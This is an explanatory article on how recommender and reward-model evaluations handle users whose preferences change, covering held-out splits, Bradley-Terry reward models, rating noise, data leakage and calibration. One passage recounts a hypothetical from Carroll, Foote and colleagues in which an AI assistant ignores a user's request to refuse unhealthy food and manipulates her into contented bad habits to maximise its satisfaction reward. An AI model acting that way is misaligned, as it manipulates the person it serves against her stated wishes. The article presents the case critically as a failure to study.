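# Static-preference evaluation metrics: how tests of recommenders and reward models treat users who change

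## What the metrics measure and what counts as a change of preference

Static-preference evaluation metrics measure how well an AI system reproduces choices people have already made. Engineers apply them mainly to recommenders and reward models. A recommender chooses which films, songs, articles or posts to show a person. A reward model gives a number to each response a chatbot might produce, and developers use those numbers to train the chatbot or to pick its best answer. In both cases, an evaluator takes recorded human choices, hides some of them from the system, and checks whether it can predict those.

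This procedure is easy to run and repeat. Using its result to judge how well a system will serve people requires the static-preference assumption, which is that a person wants the same things when the data are collected, when the test is run and after months of using the system. People's tastes do change, and researchers have tried to measure by how much. The dispute is over how those changes affect the tests.

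### Recommenders and the held-out test

A recommender learns from a usage log, which records what an earlier system showed people and how they responded. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) describes each entry as a user, an item and some attributes, such as the action taken and the time. Some entries are explicit opinions, such as ratings. Implicit entries, such as clicks, plays and purchases, are more common, and the recommender infers liking from them. A missing entry is weak evidence, since the person may have disliked the item or never come across it. The recommender uses the log to estimate how relevant each item is to each user, then shows the items with the highest estimates.

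A hypothetical viewer has watched 200 films on one service, 190 of them thrillers. She would like to learn to enjoy history documentaries, but her attention wandered when she tried a few. To run a held-out test on her, an evaluator hides 20 of the 200 films, trains the recommender on the other 180, and uses it to produce a ranked list. The score rises with the number of hidden films near the top. If the evaluator picks the 20 at random, about 19 of them will be thrillers.

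A known flaw of random selection is that the recommender may be trained on what she watched in July and tested on what she watched in March. A time-aware split avoids this by training only on earlier choices and testing only on later ones. Such a test can detect a change of taste that began before the log ended, but not one that only a different recommender would have helped cause.

Evaluators can also run an online experiment, which divides live users between two versions of a service, or a user study, in which recruits try a system under controlled conditions. But online experiments require access to a working platform, and user studies are usually small and short, so most researchers rely on logged data. Mancino and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Zangerle and Bauer, which reported that more than 70% of published recommender studies rely on offline evaluation. Mancino and colleagues also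 acknowledge that this method treats past behaviour as a meaningful proxy for preference and neglects the influence of recommendations on what users do later.

The held-out test is an unreliable measure even of present taste. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) ranked a set of recommenders using ordinary sparse logs and again using much denser user feedback, then measured how far the two rankings agreed. Agreement depended on the dataset and on the dense target they chose, and no test design was best in every case. They were concerned with missing and biased data. Changing taste is a separate problem, because even complete data would show only what users liked in the past.

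### Reward models and recorded comparisons

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots on people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect human comparisons of pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. The language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

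One such comparison comes from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many chatbots. It is the running example in a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The question was whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check a recent source. The preferred answer was GPT-4's. Zuma left office in 2018, so a person comparing the same two answers in 2017 would probably have chosen differently. The difference would come from a change in the facts rather than in anyone's taste, but it shows that a recorded preference can depend on when it was recorded.

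The usual way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden worth, *r*, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference in worth:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the answers people chose more probable. Adding ten to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a single score means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this is why evaluators look at held-out pairwise accuracy, among other checks. Held-out pairwise accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. In this basic form, *r* depends only on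 the question and the answer, not on who is asking or when.

### Drift, induced shift and reflective change

Suppose that a year later the viewer does watch history documentaries. An evaluator might want to know what caused the change and, separately, whether she endorses it.

Preference changes can be classified by their cause and by whether the person endorses them. Drift is a change that would have happened without the system under test, and an induced shift is a change that the system's behaviour produced. No part of a change can be both, but a real change can be partly one and partly the other. Either kind can also be reflective, which means that the person endorses it after considering it with adequate information and without being manipulated.

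| | She endorses the change on reflection | She does not endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Drift** | A friend takes her round some Roman ruins, and she starts looking for films about them. | A draining job leaves her wanting only the thrillers she had hoped to leave behind. |
| **Induced shift** | The service offers documentaries about historical crimes, close to what she already likes, and she comes to enjoy the wider subject. | The service plays one short, violent clip after another, and she loses patience with anything slower. |

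To tell drift from induced shift, an evaluator has to estimate how a user's preferences would have changed without the system, which nobody can observe directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggested that a "natural" change would ideally be the one a person would undergo with access to all content and the ability to take it in. Since no such person exists, they used the change a user would undergo with a recommender that picks items at random. This is a rough substitute because a random feed also influences users. For example, a viewer who rarely watched documentaries will see more of them if they make up a tenth of her feed. But it gives evaluators a definite baseline, which ordinary engagement measures (clicks, plays, time spent) lack. A system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would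 still score well on those measures if the user stayed engaged.

A viewer who starts to like documentaries may have learned something about herself, if she would have liked them all along but had only seen bad ones. Or her earlier taste may not have settled the matter, and she became a different sort of viewer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats these as different problems for an assistant. When people are only learning, the assistant can aim at the preferences they would have if they were better informed. It has no such target when their values genuinely change, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

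### Endorsing one's own wants

The idea that people have attitudes towards their own desires owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. His 1971 paper on free will, as summarised in course notes from Pomona College, distinguishes a first-order desire, which is a desire to do something, from a second-order desire, which is a desire to have a certain desire. A person has a second-order volition when they also want that desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving, in order to understand patients, but doesn't want to act on it. The doctor has the second-order desire without the volition. The viewer has both, since she wants an appetite for documentaries and wants it to decide what she watches on a Friday night. Her case illustrates the gap between actual preferences, which are what a person is drawn to choose, and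 ideal preferences, which are what the same person would like to want.

Frankfurt held that a person makes a desire their own by identifying with it. In his 2004 lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, he argued that responsibility for one's character depends on this present act and "not the story of how we came to be" in our situation (Frankfurt, 2005). He gives the example of a willing addict, who could not resist the drug but is delighted with the addiction, and so, in Frankfurt's view, takes the drug freely. By the same reasoning, a user whom a feed had made compulsive would have no complaint if they were happy about it.

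Many philosophers find this too permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* classes Frankfurt's account as "coherentist", meaning that it requires only that a person's motives fit their higher-order attitudes. Rival accounts also require that the person be able to question those attitudes. On these accounts, someone indoctrinated through their education is governed by those who indoctrinated them, even if that person sincerely approves of the result. The definition of reflective change above is in line with the rival accounts because it rules out manipulation, so an evaluator who uses it has to know how the endorsement came about.

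The philosopher Agnes Callard studies an earlier stage, when a person is trying to acquire a value they cannot yet feel. Someone who sets out to appreciate classical music, for example, cannot yet tell what is good about it. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) argues that this pursuit can be rational and that it involves a distinct kind of reason. The learner knows that their grasp of the value is defective and acts to improve it. Callard also argues that such reasons cannot be extrapolated from a person's current desires, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying values one already has. If Callard is right, asking what the viewer would want if she were better informed may still miss what the viewer is doing. A recommender might still predict the viewer's change, for example from other viewers who made it, but prediction does not address Callard's question of what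 justifies the pursuit.

Aspiration is also hard to recognise. In a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, Thomason (2019) describes someone trying to like yoga who may be unable to tell whether they feel relaxed or are telling themselves so. Their friends may not be able to tell either, and social pressure to have respectable tastes makes it harder. The same problem arises with documentaries, since many people like the idea of being someone who watches them. Thomason also doubts that people usually change through conscious aspiration. Some get up early for practical reasons and find one day that they have become morning people.

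Changes of preference are harder to evaluate when the system influences its users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who for health reasons asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly content. By then she endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she made the request.

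People asked afterwards may therefore have been shaped by the system, while people asked beforehand may, if Callard is right, not yet be able to appreciate what they would gain. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also reviews decades of research in which people assembled their preferences while answering, so that the wording of the question changed the answer. The data alone can't settle the matter either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues kept the mathematics of one example fixed, changed only the story around it, and found that influence which had looked sinister could come to look desirable. The viewer is an easier case than Alice, because a turn to documentaries would fulfil the wish she started with, whereas Alice's change went against hers. A metric that credited every change users approved of afterwards would give Alice's assistant a perfect score, which is the best reason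 for keeping some fixed point of reference.

### Three separate claims

Critics of static-preference metrics tend to treat three separate claims as one. The fixity claim is that the tests are based on the assumption that preferences don't change. The penalty claim is that the tests give lower scores to systems that support reflective change. The entrenchment claim is that choosing systems by these tests keeps people's preferences from changing, which some researchers call lock-in.

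Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that most methods for aligning AI systems with human values treat the preferences they elicit as static, and also as asocial, meaning independent of other people's preferences and of social norms. They point out that people adapt to what is available to them, learn, reconsider their values, and sometimes set out to change them by practising an art or taking up a new way of life. They consider the static assumption reasonable when a system deals with people over short periods and apart from their wider social context, but not when an assistant stays with someone for years. In their view, a good assistant lets a person's values grow through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them.

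The claim that these metrics assume fixed preferences needs two qualifications. First, a held-out test only counts correct predictions of recorded choices, which requires no assumption about the future. Someone makes that assumption when they read the count as a forecast of how well the system will serve people. Second, reward models often target something other than a user's tastes. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves observe, the people who label comparisons for RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than report what they would want as users. A standard of helpfulness may stay valid even as users' tastes change.

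A metric can assume that preferences stay fixed without penalising a recommender when its users change. If a viewer had already begun watching documentaries before the log ended, a recommender that offered her more of them could score well on a test designed without any thought of change. A metric can also allow for change and still penalise some of it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built their measure around changing preferences, but it penalises departures from a short list of shifts they consider safe. It could therefore give a lower score to a service that helped the viewer towards documentaries faster than a random feed would. They acknowledge that the measure will sometimes penalise harmless systems, and they say they do not want a recommender that tries to hold preferences still.

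Entrenchment is a claim about people, so scores alone cannot establish it. A test might penalize every recommender that supports change while viewers keep changing through friends, school and other services. Tastes could also stay the same without any penalty, if none of the candidate systems supported change. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Showing fixity requires examining how evaluators build a test and what they infer from it. Showing a penalty requires comparing the scores of a system that supports an endorsed change with those of one that does not, and showing entrenchment requires tracking what happens to people after a company chooses a system by its score.

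## How much preferences change and how tests tell change from noise

Researchers can check the static-preference assumption by asking people what they like, waiting a few weeks, and asking again. But people may also give different answers when their tastes have stayed the same, because they were tired, misread the question or had no firm opinion. A changed answer can therefore reflect either a change of preference or an error, and recommender researchers have usually treated it as an error.

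### Thirteen weeks of ratings

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants notice that a user's preferences have changed. The best of 25 models answered 52.8% of its questions correctly. To get a realistic figure for how often preferences change, its designers surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, then released the 83,024 ratings they collected. In every survey, participants used a seven-point scale to rate the same 52 everyday preferences, such as spicy food, crowded places and competitive environments.

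Participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Someone planning a first camping trip, for example, might have picked early mornings and unfamiliar food. In the next survey, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six preferences again. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, which is the distance from neutral to either end of the scale. Of the 470 events that had happened or were underway and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average.

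The share of events that count as changing preferences falls from 69.6% with a threshold of one point to 45.7% with two points and 6.6% with four.

Some of these movements may be noise. Li and colleagues do not report how often a rating moves by three points when nothing has happened. If each rating had a 5% chance of moving that far by accident, independently of the others, about 3% of events would meet the definition without any real change. If the chance were 13%, about 18% of events would, which is as many as the study found. The released data could help to settle this, because participants also rated six preferences for delayed and cancelled events, which Li and colleagues left out of their count. A researcher could check how often those ratings moved anyway.

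The participants were also unusual. Nearly all were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so they probably had more practice at rating things than most people. Still, 17.5% is a useful rough figure for large shifts around a new experience, as long as readers treat it as change and noise combined. Any real change in it would count as drift, since the study didn't test a recommender.

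### Treating a changed answer as an error

Recommender researchers were asking people to repeat their ratings as early as the 1990s. *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) described a film recommender that people used by email. Six weeks after 100 early users first rated a list of films, the researchers asked them to rate it again, and 22 did. The researchers dropped three users whose ratings were exactly the same as before, because they had evidently copied their old answers. For the remaining 19, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

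Hill and colleagues used this number to work out how accurate any recommender could be. They assumed that a rating is a person's true feeling about a film plus random noise. When two ratings are compared, both contain noise, but when a rating is compared with the true feeling, only the rating does. By standard statistical theory, the highest possible correlation between predictions and ratings is then the square root of 0.83, or 0.91. Their own method reached 0.62, so they saw plenty of room for improvement. The calculation assumes that nobody changed their mind about a film within the six weeks.

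Later researchers named this kind of limit the "magic barrier". Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, give it a precise form. They write each rating as the user's expected rating for that film plus an error that averages zero:

rating = expected rating + noise

Even an ideal recommender, which always predicts the expected rating, would be wrong by the amount of the noise. The magic barrier is the typical size of that error, the square root of the average variance of the noise. Said and Bellogín list change of taste among several reasons why someone might rate a film differently the second time, but they treat all such differences as noise "for the sake of convenience".

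To estimate the barrier, they used a survey by the film site Moviepilot, in which 306 users gave 6,299 new ratings to films they had already rated. Suppose a user first gave a film 8 out of 10 and now gives it 4. The method takes the average, 6, as the expected rating and treats both answers as off by 2. But if the user really did like the film less, a recommender that detected the change would predict 4 and have no error on the new rating. With enough users like this one, such a recommender could score better than the barrier. Said and Bellogín consider any improvement beyond the barrier meaningless, because the system may only be fitting noise. An evaluator who followed that rule could dismiss a recommender that had correctly predicted changes in users' preferences.

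They also propose spotting inconsistent users from ordinary logs by measuring how widely each user's ratings vary within each genre. Users with steady ratings count as "easy" and the others as "difficult". The viewer from the previous section, who is trying to learn to like history documentaries, would become more difficult by this measure if she rated them 3 at first and 8 later.

Noise, however, can be large enough to change which recommender scores best. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had 67 people rate film and television trailers five times each, with other trailers mixed in as distractors. Only 35% rated consistently, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more. When the researchers scored three recommenders against each round of answers, the order of the three changed from round to round. A company choosing between two good systems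 could therefore be choosing by chance. Jasberg and Sizov also estimated how far noise limited accuracy in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. Assuming that Netflix users were as inconsistent as their own participants, they concluded that the winning entry could still have cut its error by about 20% before reaching the limit set by noise.

Other researchers try to remove the noise from the data. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) asked users to rate items again and used the new ratings to correct the old ones, which made recommendations considerably more accurate. Since users won't re-rate everything, they also studied how much re-rating only some items would help. *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (2025) describes a family of methods that look for inconsistent ratings and then remove or correct them. Better accuracy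 does not prove that the deleted ratings were mistakes, because deleting real changes of mind can also leave a record that is easier to predict.

The same issue arises with annotators who compare chatbot answers for reward models. Developers can measure intra-annotator agreement by showing an annotator an old comparison again and checking whether they make the same choice. An annotator with fixed preferences who makes a random slip 10% of the time will agree with their earlier choice 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for two correct choices, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two slips). An annotator who never slips but has changed their mind about 18% of the comparisons would get the same score, so 82% agreement doesn't establish a 10% error rate. Dropping annotators with low self-agreement therefore removes people who have reconsidered as well as people who weren't paying attention.

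### Why two ratings are not enough

Two rounds of ratings cannot separate noise from preference change, because noise and change both lower the agreement between rounds. With a third round, noise and change affect agreement differently.

Suppose Hill and colleagues had collected ratings a third time, after another six weeks, and the second and third ratings had also correlated at 0.83. The correlation between the first and third ratings would then help distinguish change from noise. If tastes were fixed and all the disagreement was noise, the longer gap would make no difference, and this correlation would also be 0.83. If the ratings contained no noise and tastes were changing, the changes would add up over the twelve weeks, and the correlation would fall to 0.83 × 0.83, or 0.69. A value in between would suggest a mixture of change and noise.

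| Cause of disagreement | First and second ratings | Second and third ratings | First and third ratings | Reliability | Best possible prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All noise | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Some of each | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| All change | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences in feeling. It equals the product of the first two correlations divided by the third. Its square root is the highest correlation a recommender could reach if it kept up with people's current tastes. Hill and colleagues had only the first column of numbers, which is the same in every row. Their ceiling of 0.91 is correct if nobody's taste changed, and too low otherwise.

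The method comes from a 1969 paper by D. R. Heise, and researchers still use it. The *heise* function for the statistical language R calculates reliability and stability from any three rounds of a survey. The method must assume that ratings are equally noisy each time and that errors in one round are unrelated to errors in the next, so its estimates would be wrong if people copied their old answers. It also assumes that a person's next taste depends on their present taste and not on earlier ones. Someone who likes horror films every October and loses interest by December violates this assumption, and the method would count some of this real change as noise.

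*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even small departures from the assumed pattern of change can badly bias the estimates. They can also vary widely from sample to sample, particularly when tastes change a lot, so 19 people would be far too few. Because the method relies on correlations, it also misses any shift that everyone shares. If every user rated every film one point lower, the correlations would stay the same.

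With more rounds, researchers can check some of the assumptions as well as apply them. Li and colleagues tracked 52 preferences over seven rounds each, which is enough to estimate how much of the movement was noise. That estimate would describe a group of people, but a single person's ratings can still be ambiguous. If a viewer rates documentaries 3, then 8, then 8 again, a lasting change is the more likely explanation, but the viewer could also have rated generously two days in a row.

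### A field test of preferences during use

Random assignment is another way to deal with noise. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used it to test whether preferences stay fixed while people use a recommender. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from each result. It has to balance trying options it has little data on against returning to ones that have done well. The standard version assumes that each option has a fixed average payoff. For a recommender, this means assuming that how much a user enjoys a genre doesn't depend on what the recommender has already shown them.

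Liu and colleagues asked paid online participants to read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rate each one from 1 to 9. One group of 40 saw the series in rotation, and another group of 38 saw all ten comics from one series before moving to the next. Both groups read the same comics, so if preferences were fixed, the average rating for each series should have been about the same in both.

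The two groups rated three of the five series differently, in a session that took less than half an hour. The group that saw the series in rotation rated the liberal political cartoons 0.57 points higher, the conservative ones 0.45 points higher and the family comic 0.29 points higher. The researchers found no reliable difference for the office and gag comics. Ordinary inconsistency is a poor explanation for the gaps, because it should affect both groups alike and mostly average out.

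The averages also combined two groups with opposite preferences. Daily comic readers gave ratings about 0.4 to 0.7 points higher when each series came in a block, while less frequent readers preferred the rotation by about 0.6 to 1.5 points. This could mean that the two groups tire of repetition at different rates. But each subgroup had only 16 to 23 people, and the differences ran in the same direction for all five series, so a few generous raters in one group could account for part of the pattern. The published confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because the researchers calculated them by resampling individual ratings rather than people.

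Liu and colleagues screened out careless participants by asking questions with a right answer, such as how many characters appeared in a comic. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed. Unlike a filter that removes people whose answers contradict their earlier ones, this check does not exclude anyone for changing their opinion. When asked later, participants correctly recalled whether they had read a particular comic about 90% of the time. They correctly recalled whether they had rated it 5 or higher only about 70% of the time, and guessing would have been right half the time. Asking people to recall what they used to like is therefore a weak substitute for asking them at the time.

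The differences in this experiment came from the order of the comics, so they are evidence that a recommender can affect how much people enjoy what it shows them, but weaker evidence that it can change their tastes. Liu and colleagues chose comics partly because few people have strong feelings about them, and they acknowledge that reading 50 in one sitting is unusual and may be boring. Participants answered a final survey right after reading. Without ratings from a later day, it is impossible to know whether their tastes had changed or they were just tired of political cartoons after ten in a row.

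## How recommender tests score a change of taste

Few researchers can run an experiment like the one with the comics, so most rely on held-out tests. If a user's taste changed during the period the log covers, the effect on the score depends on the scoring formula and on which choices the evaluator hides.

### Scoring a prediction

Early recommender researchers tried to predict the rating a person would give. They scored their predictions by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. If a recommender predicts 8, 6 and 4 for three films and the viewer rates them 7, 6 and 8, the errors are 1, 0 and 4, and the RMSE is about 2.4. A lower RMSE is better, and one large error raises it more than several small errors with the same total.

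Suppose a viewer rated history documentaries 3 out of 10 for one year and 8 out of 10 the next, and the evaluator hides the same number of ratings from each year. A recommender that ignores dates and always predicts 3 has an RMSE of about 3.5, and so does one that always predicts 8. One that always predicts 5.5 has an RMSE of 2.5, which is the best possible score for a recommender that ignores dates, even though its prediction was wrong in both years.

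*User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) recounts that accurate rating predictions did not necessarily lead to better recommendations. Researchers now mostly score ranked lists. Recall at *k* is the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the first *k* places. Hit rate at *k* is the share of users who have at least one hidden item in those places. If the evaluator hides one item per user, the two are equal.

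A third score, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), also depends on how high the hidden items appear:

nDCG = (sum of 1 / log₂(position + 1) over the hidden items found) / (highest possible sum)

With one hidden item, nDCG is 1 if the item comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0.29 if it comes tenth. The penalty for suggesting something unfamiliar therefore depends on which score is used. If a recommender puts a documentary first and pushes a hidden thriller to second, recall at 10 stays the same but nDCG falls by more than a third. If it keeps the thriller first and puts the documentary tenth, neither score falls.

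To score a list, evaluators must also decide which log entries count as liking something. Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Split*, follow a common practice and count any rating or review as a positive signal. Under that rule, a viewer who hated documentaries and came to love them shows no change, because a rating of 3 counts the same as a rating of 8. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, object that this practice counts ratings known to express dislike as liking. Keeping only high ratings would make the viewer's change visible, but they point out that it also makes the data cleaner than what a real service collects.

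### Choosing what to hide

Under random hold-out, the evaluator hides entries regardless of date. This treats a choice from five years ago and one from last week as equally good evidence of the same taste. Hidasi and Czapp consider random hold-out appropriate only if preferences are "long-term and mostly static". They think this assumption is false because interests shift, catalogues change and services run promotions.

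In last-item hold-out, often called leave-one-out, the evaluator hides each user's most recent choice and trains the recommender on the rest. This method allows for changes in taste, but the evaluator must assume that the log lists choices in their true order and that a single choice is a fair sample of what the person now likes.

With a single cut-off date, the evaluator trains the recommender on everything that all users did before the date and tests it on what they did afterwards. Mancino and colleagues consider this the closest of the time-ordered methods to real use, since a company can train only on what has already happened. The evaluator must assume that earlier patterns still hold during the test period, or that the recommender can keep up as they change. Gusak and colleagues set the date in eight datasets so that the last tenth of each log came after it, and the resulting test periods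 ranged from eight days to about three years.

### Eight thrillers, then two documentaries

Suppose a log contains eight thrillers followed by two documentaries. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a list of the right genre always contains the hidden film. The table gives the recall of three possible lists.

| Recommended list | One film hidden at random | Last film hidden | Cut-off after the sixth film | Cut-off after the eighth film |
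|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only thrillers | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only documentaries | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only musicals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person and the lists are the same in every column, but the thriller list does better on one test, worse on two and equally well on another. This example supports Mancino and colleagues' recommendation to read any score as a property of the recommender and the test together.

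The claim that these tests assume preferences stay the same is therefore true of random hold-out but too strong for the others. A time-ordered test can give a perfect score to a recommender that notices a change in taste, even if the change did not last. If a user's last two films were documentaries only because a friend was visiting, the scores would be the same.

These scores are also averages over many users, most of whom may not have changed. Suppose 95 users out of 100 finish with their usual genre and five finish with a new one. A recommender that always offers the usual genre scores 0.95. Another recommender correctly predicts all five changes but wrongly predicts a change for six of the other users, so it scores 0.94. An evaluator who looks only at the average would pick the first recommender, even though it misses all five changes.

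The musicals score zero in every column because the person had not watched any. If the log had ended after the eighth thriller, when the person had begun to wish they liked documentaries, a list that would have introduced them to documentaries would also have scored zero, however well it would have worked. Time-ordered tests can therefore credit drift, including drift that an earlier recommender helped cause, but not a change that needs the new system's help.

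Hidasi and Czapp acknowledge that a recommender that predicted behaviour perfectly would suggest the same items that users would have found on their own. They still defend prediction as a satisfactory test, because how well a recommender predicts behaviour loosely correlates with how well it performs on a live service.

More critically, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) argue in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that researchers treat preference as a stable truth and still fit models to historical data, even though they have replaced RMSE with ranking scores. They say that even predicting the next click ties a recommender to the path a user has already taken and to whatever influenced that path. Their claim that researchers assume stable preferences is too strong for the time-ordered tests, as the example shows. But they also object that evaluators test whether a recommender can find what users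 found anyway, rather than whether it can find them something better, and this objection applies to every column of the table.

This example gives some support to the penalty claim, that tests give lower scores to systems that support reflective change. Places on a list are limited, so a recommender that gives some of them to an unfamiliar genre risks pushing a hidden item off the list and gains no score in return. The loss may be small if the unfamiliar items sit near the bottom. The example does not measure the loss for real systems.

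### Leaks and unreliable dates

Random and last-item hold-out can also make changes of taste look easier to predict than they are. *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (Sun, 2023) explains this problem, which researchers call data leakage. Users stop using a service at different times, so one person's last choice may come years before another's. If the evaluator hides only last choices, the recommender trains on choices that other users made after the one it has to predict.

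Suppose a documentary series comes out in May and becomes a hit in June, and a viewer's last recorded choice is to watch it in May. A recommender trained on what everyone else watched in June puts the series near the top of her list for May. The test counts this as a correct prediction of a change in her taste, although a live system in May would not have had the June data. Training only on data from before a single cut-off date, and testing only on later choices, prevents this.

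Hidasi and Czapp checked whether such leaks make the test easier. They counted how many pairs of items that users chose one after the other in the test had also occurred in training. On two shopping datasets, a split by date left fewer shared pairs than last-item hold-out did. On a third, which covered only 18 days, the two were similar. They concluded that letting training and test periods overlap makes the problem easier than the one a live recommender faces.

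Leakage also affects comparisons with a simple method that recommends the most popular items. Sun found this comparison in 26% of a sample of papers from the main recommender conference. Researchers usually count popularity over the whole training period, which can be more than ten years, whereas a real bestseller list covers a week or a month. Sun cites earlier work in which counting popularity more realistically improved the method's performance by at least 70% on MovieLens, a widely used set of film ratings. The usual count assumes that the public's taste stays fixed, and comparison with the weaker method it produces makes new recommenders look better than they are.

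Time-ordered tests have their own problem, because the dates in a log may not be when people made their choices. MovieLens records when someone rated a film, not when they watched it. In one version of the dataset, Gusak and colleagues found a median gap of zero seconds between consecutive ratings, and of 17 seconds before the last rating, which is the one an evaluator would hide. Many users were evidently working through a list of films they had already seen, so predicting the last rating from the one before it reveals very little about how their tastes changed over months.

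Even the order of ratings can be artificial. Hidasi and Czapp found that 27% of the ratings in another version of MovieLens had the same timestamp as another rating by the same user, and the file lists such ratings by film number. When they removed the part of a recommender that learns from the order of choices, recall at 5 fell by 26% on MovieLens but by less than 1% on a set of Amazon beauty reviews. They attribute the MovieLens drop to the sorting.

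The evaluator still has to choose which later items to test after setting a single cut-off date. Gusak and colleagues' standard test has the recommender predict every choice after the date in turn, using everything the user did before that choice. They trained three kinds of recommender with more than 100 settings each, and measured how closely other tests reproduced the standard test's ranking. On their scale, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

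| What the evaluator hides | Agreement with the standard test (nDCG at 10) |
|---|---|
| One random choice after the date | 0.91 |
| The last choice after the date | 0.83 |
| Each user's last choice, with no common date | 0.71 |
| The first choice after the date | 0.62 |
| All choices after the date, predicted at once | 0.43 |

These options treat a change of taste differently. Suppose the date falls after the eighth thriller. If the recommender must predict both documentaries at once, it has data only on thrillers. If it predicts them in turn, it can use the first documentary to predict the second. A recommender that adapts after a single new choice would then get the first wrong and the second right, for a score of 0.5, while one that never adapts would score 0. Recommenders that follow a change quickly therefore score higher on the standard test.

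Gusak and colleagues advise against testing on the first choice after the cutoff date, because it tends to follow a long break and is not typical of what a recommender has to predict. In the larger version of MovieLens they used, the median break before that choice was about 245 days, compared with 14 seconds in the standard test. Recommenders also scored worse on that choice. But a choice made after eight months away may be the most informative one in the log for an evaluator interested in changing tastes.

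### What researchers use

Sun counted the evaluation methods in 88 papers from the ACM Recommender Systems conference between 2020 and 2022. Random hold-out was the most common, used in 30 papers. Another 22 hid each user's last choice or last few choices, and 17 used a single cut-off date. Fifteen simulated a live service, mostly because their algorithms learn by trial and error, and four moved a window through time. The papers in the first two groups, about 59% of the total, ignored any common timeline.

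Gusak and colleagues reviewed 75 papers from 2022 to 2024 on recommenders that model the order of a person's choices. They found that 77.3% used last-item hold-out, 16% used a common cut-off date, and only 6.7% combined a common date with the task of predicting the next item. Last-item hold-out, the most popular test, allows a person's taste to change but lets information from the future leak into training.

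Most papers also report one score for the whole period. Scheidt and Beel (2021), in *Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, found that 89% of the 55 papers that evaluated algorithms at the 2020 conference did so. They then tested six algorithms on ten datasets, repeating the test each month or year as the log grew. Scores changed over time on 90% of the datasets, and the ranking of the algorithms changed on 60%. On larger datasets, the ranking tended to settle after the first few rounds. Much of the change may therefore have come from the additional data rather than from shifts in users' tastes, but a single score would hide changes of either kind.

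### Scoring a list by its match to the past

Accuracy tests can reward a recommender for ignoring some of a user's existing tastes. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. If a recommender knows nothing else, its best chance of matching a film hidden by the test is to always suggest a romance, which will be the right genre 70% of the time. Suggesting each genre in proportion to the person's history would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

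Steck, who worked at Netflix, found the same effect in MovieLens data. For the 10% of users whose recommendations differed most from their viewing histories, documentaries made up about 3% of the films they had watched, but a recommender trained for accuracy included almost none in the 50 films it suggested.

Steck's remedy is calibration, which means matching the mix of genres in the list to the mix in the user's history. The score measures the distance between the two:

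C = Σ p(g) × ln(p(g) / q(g))

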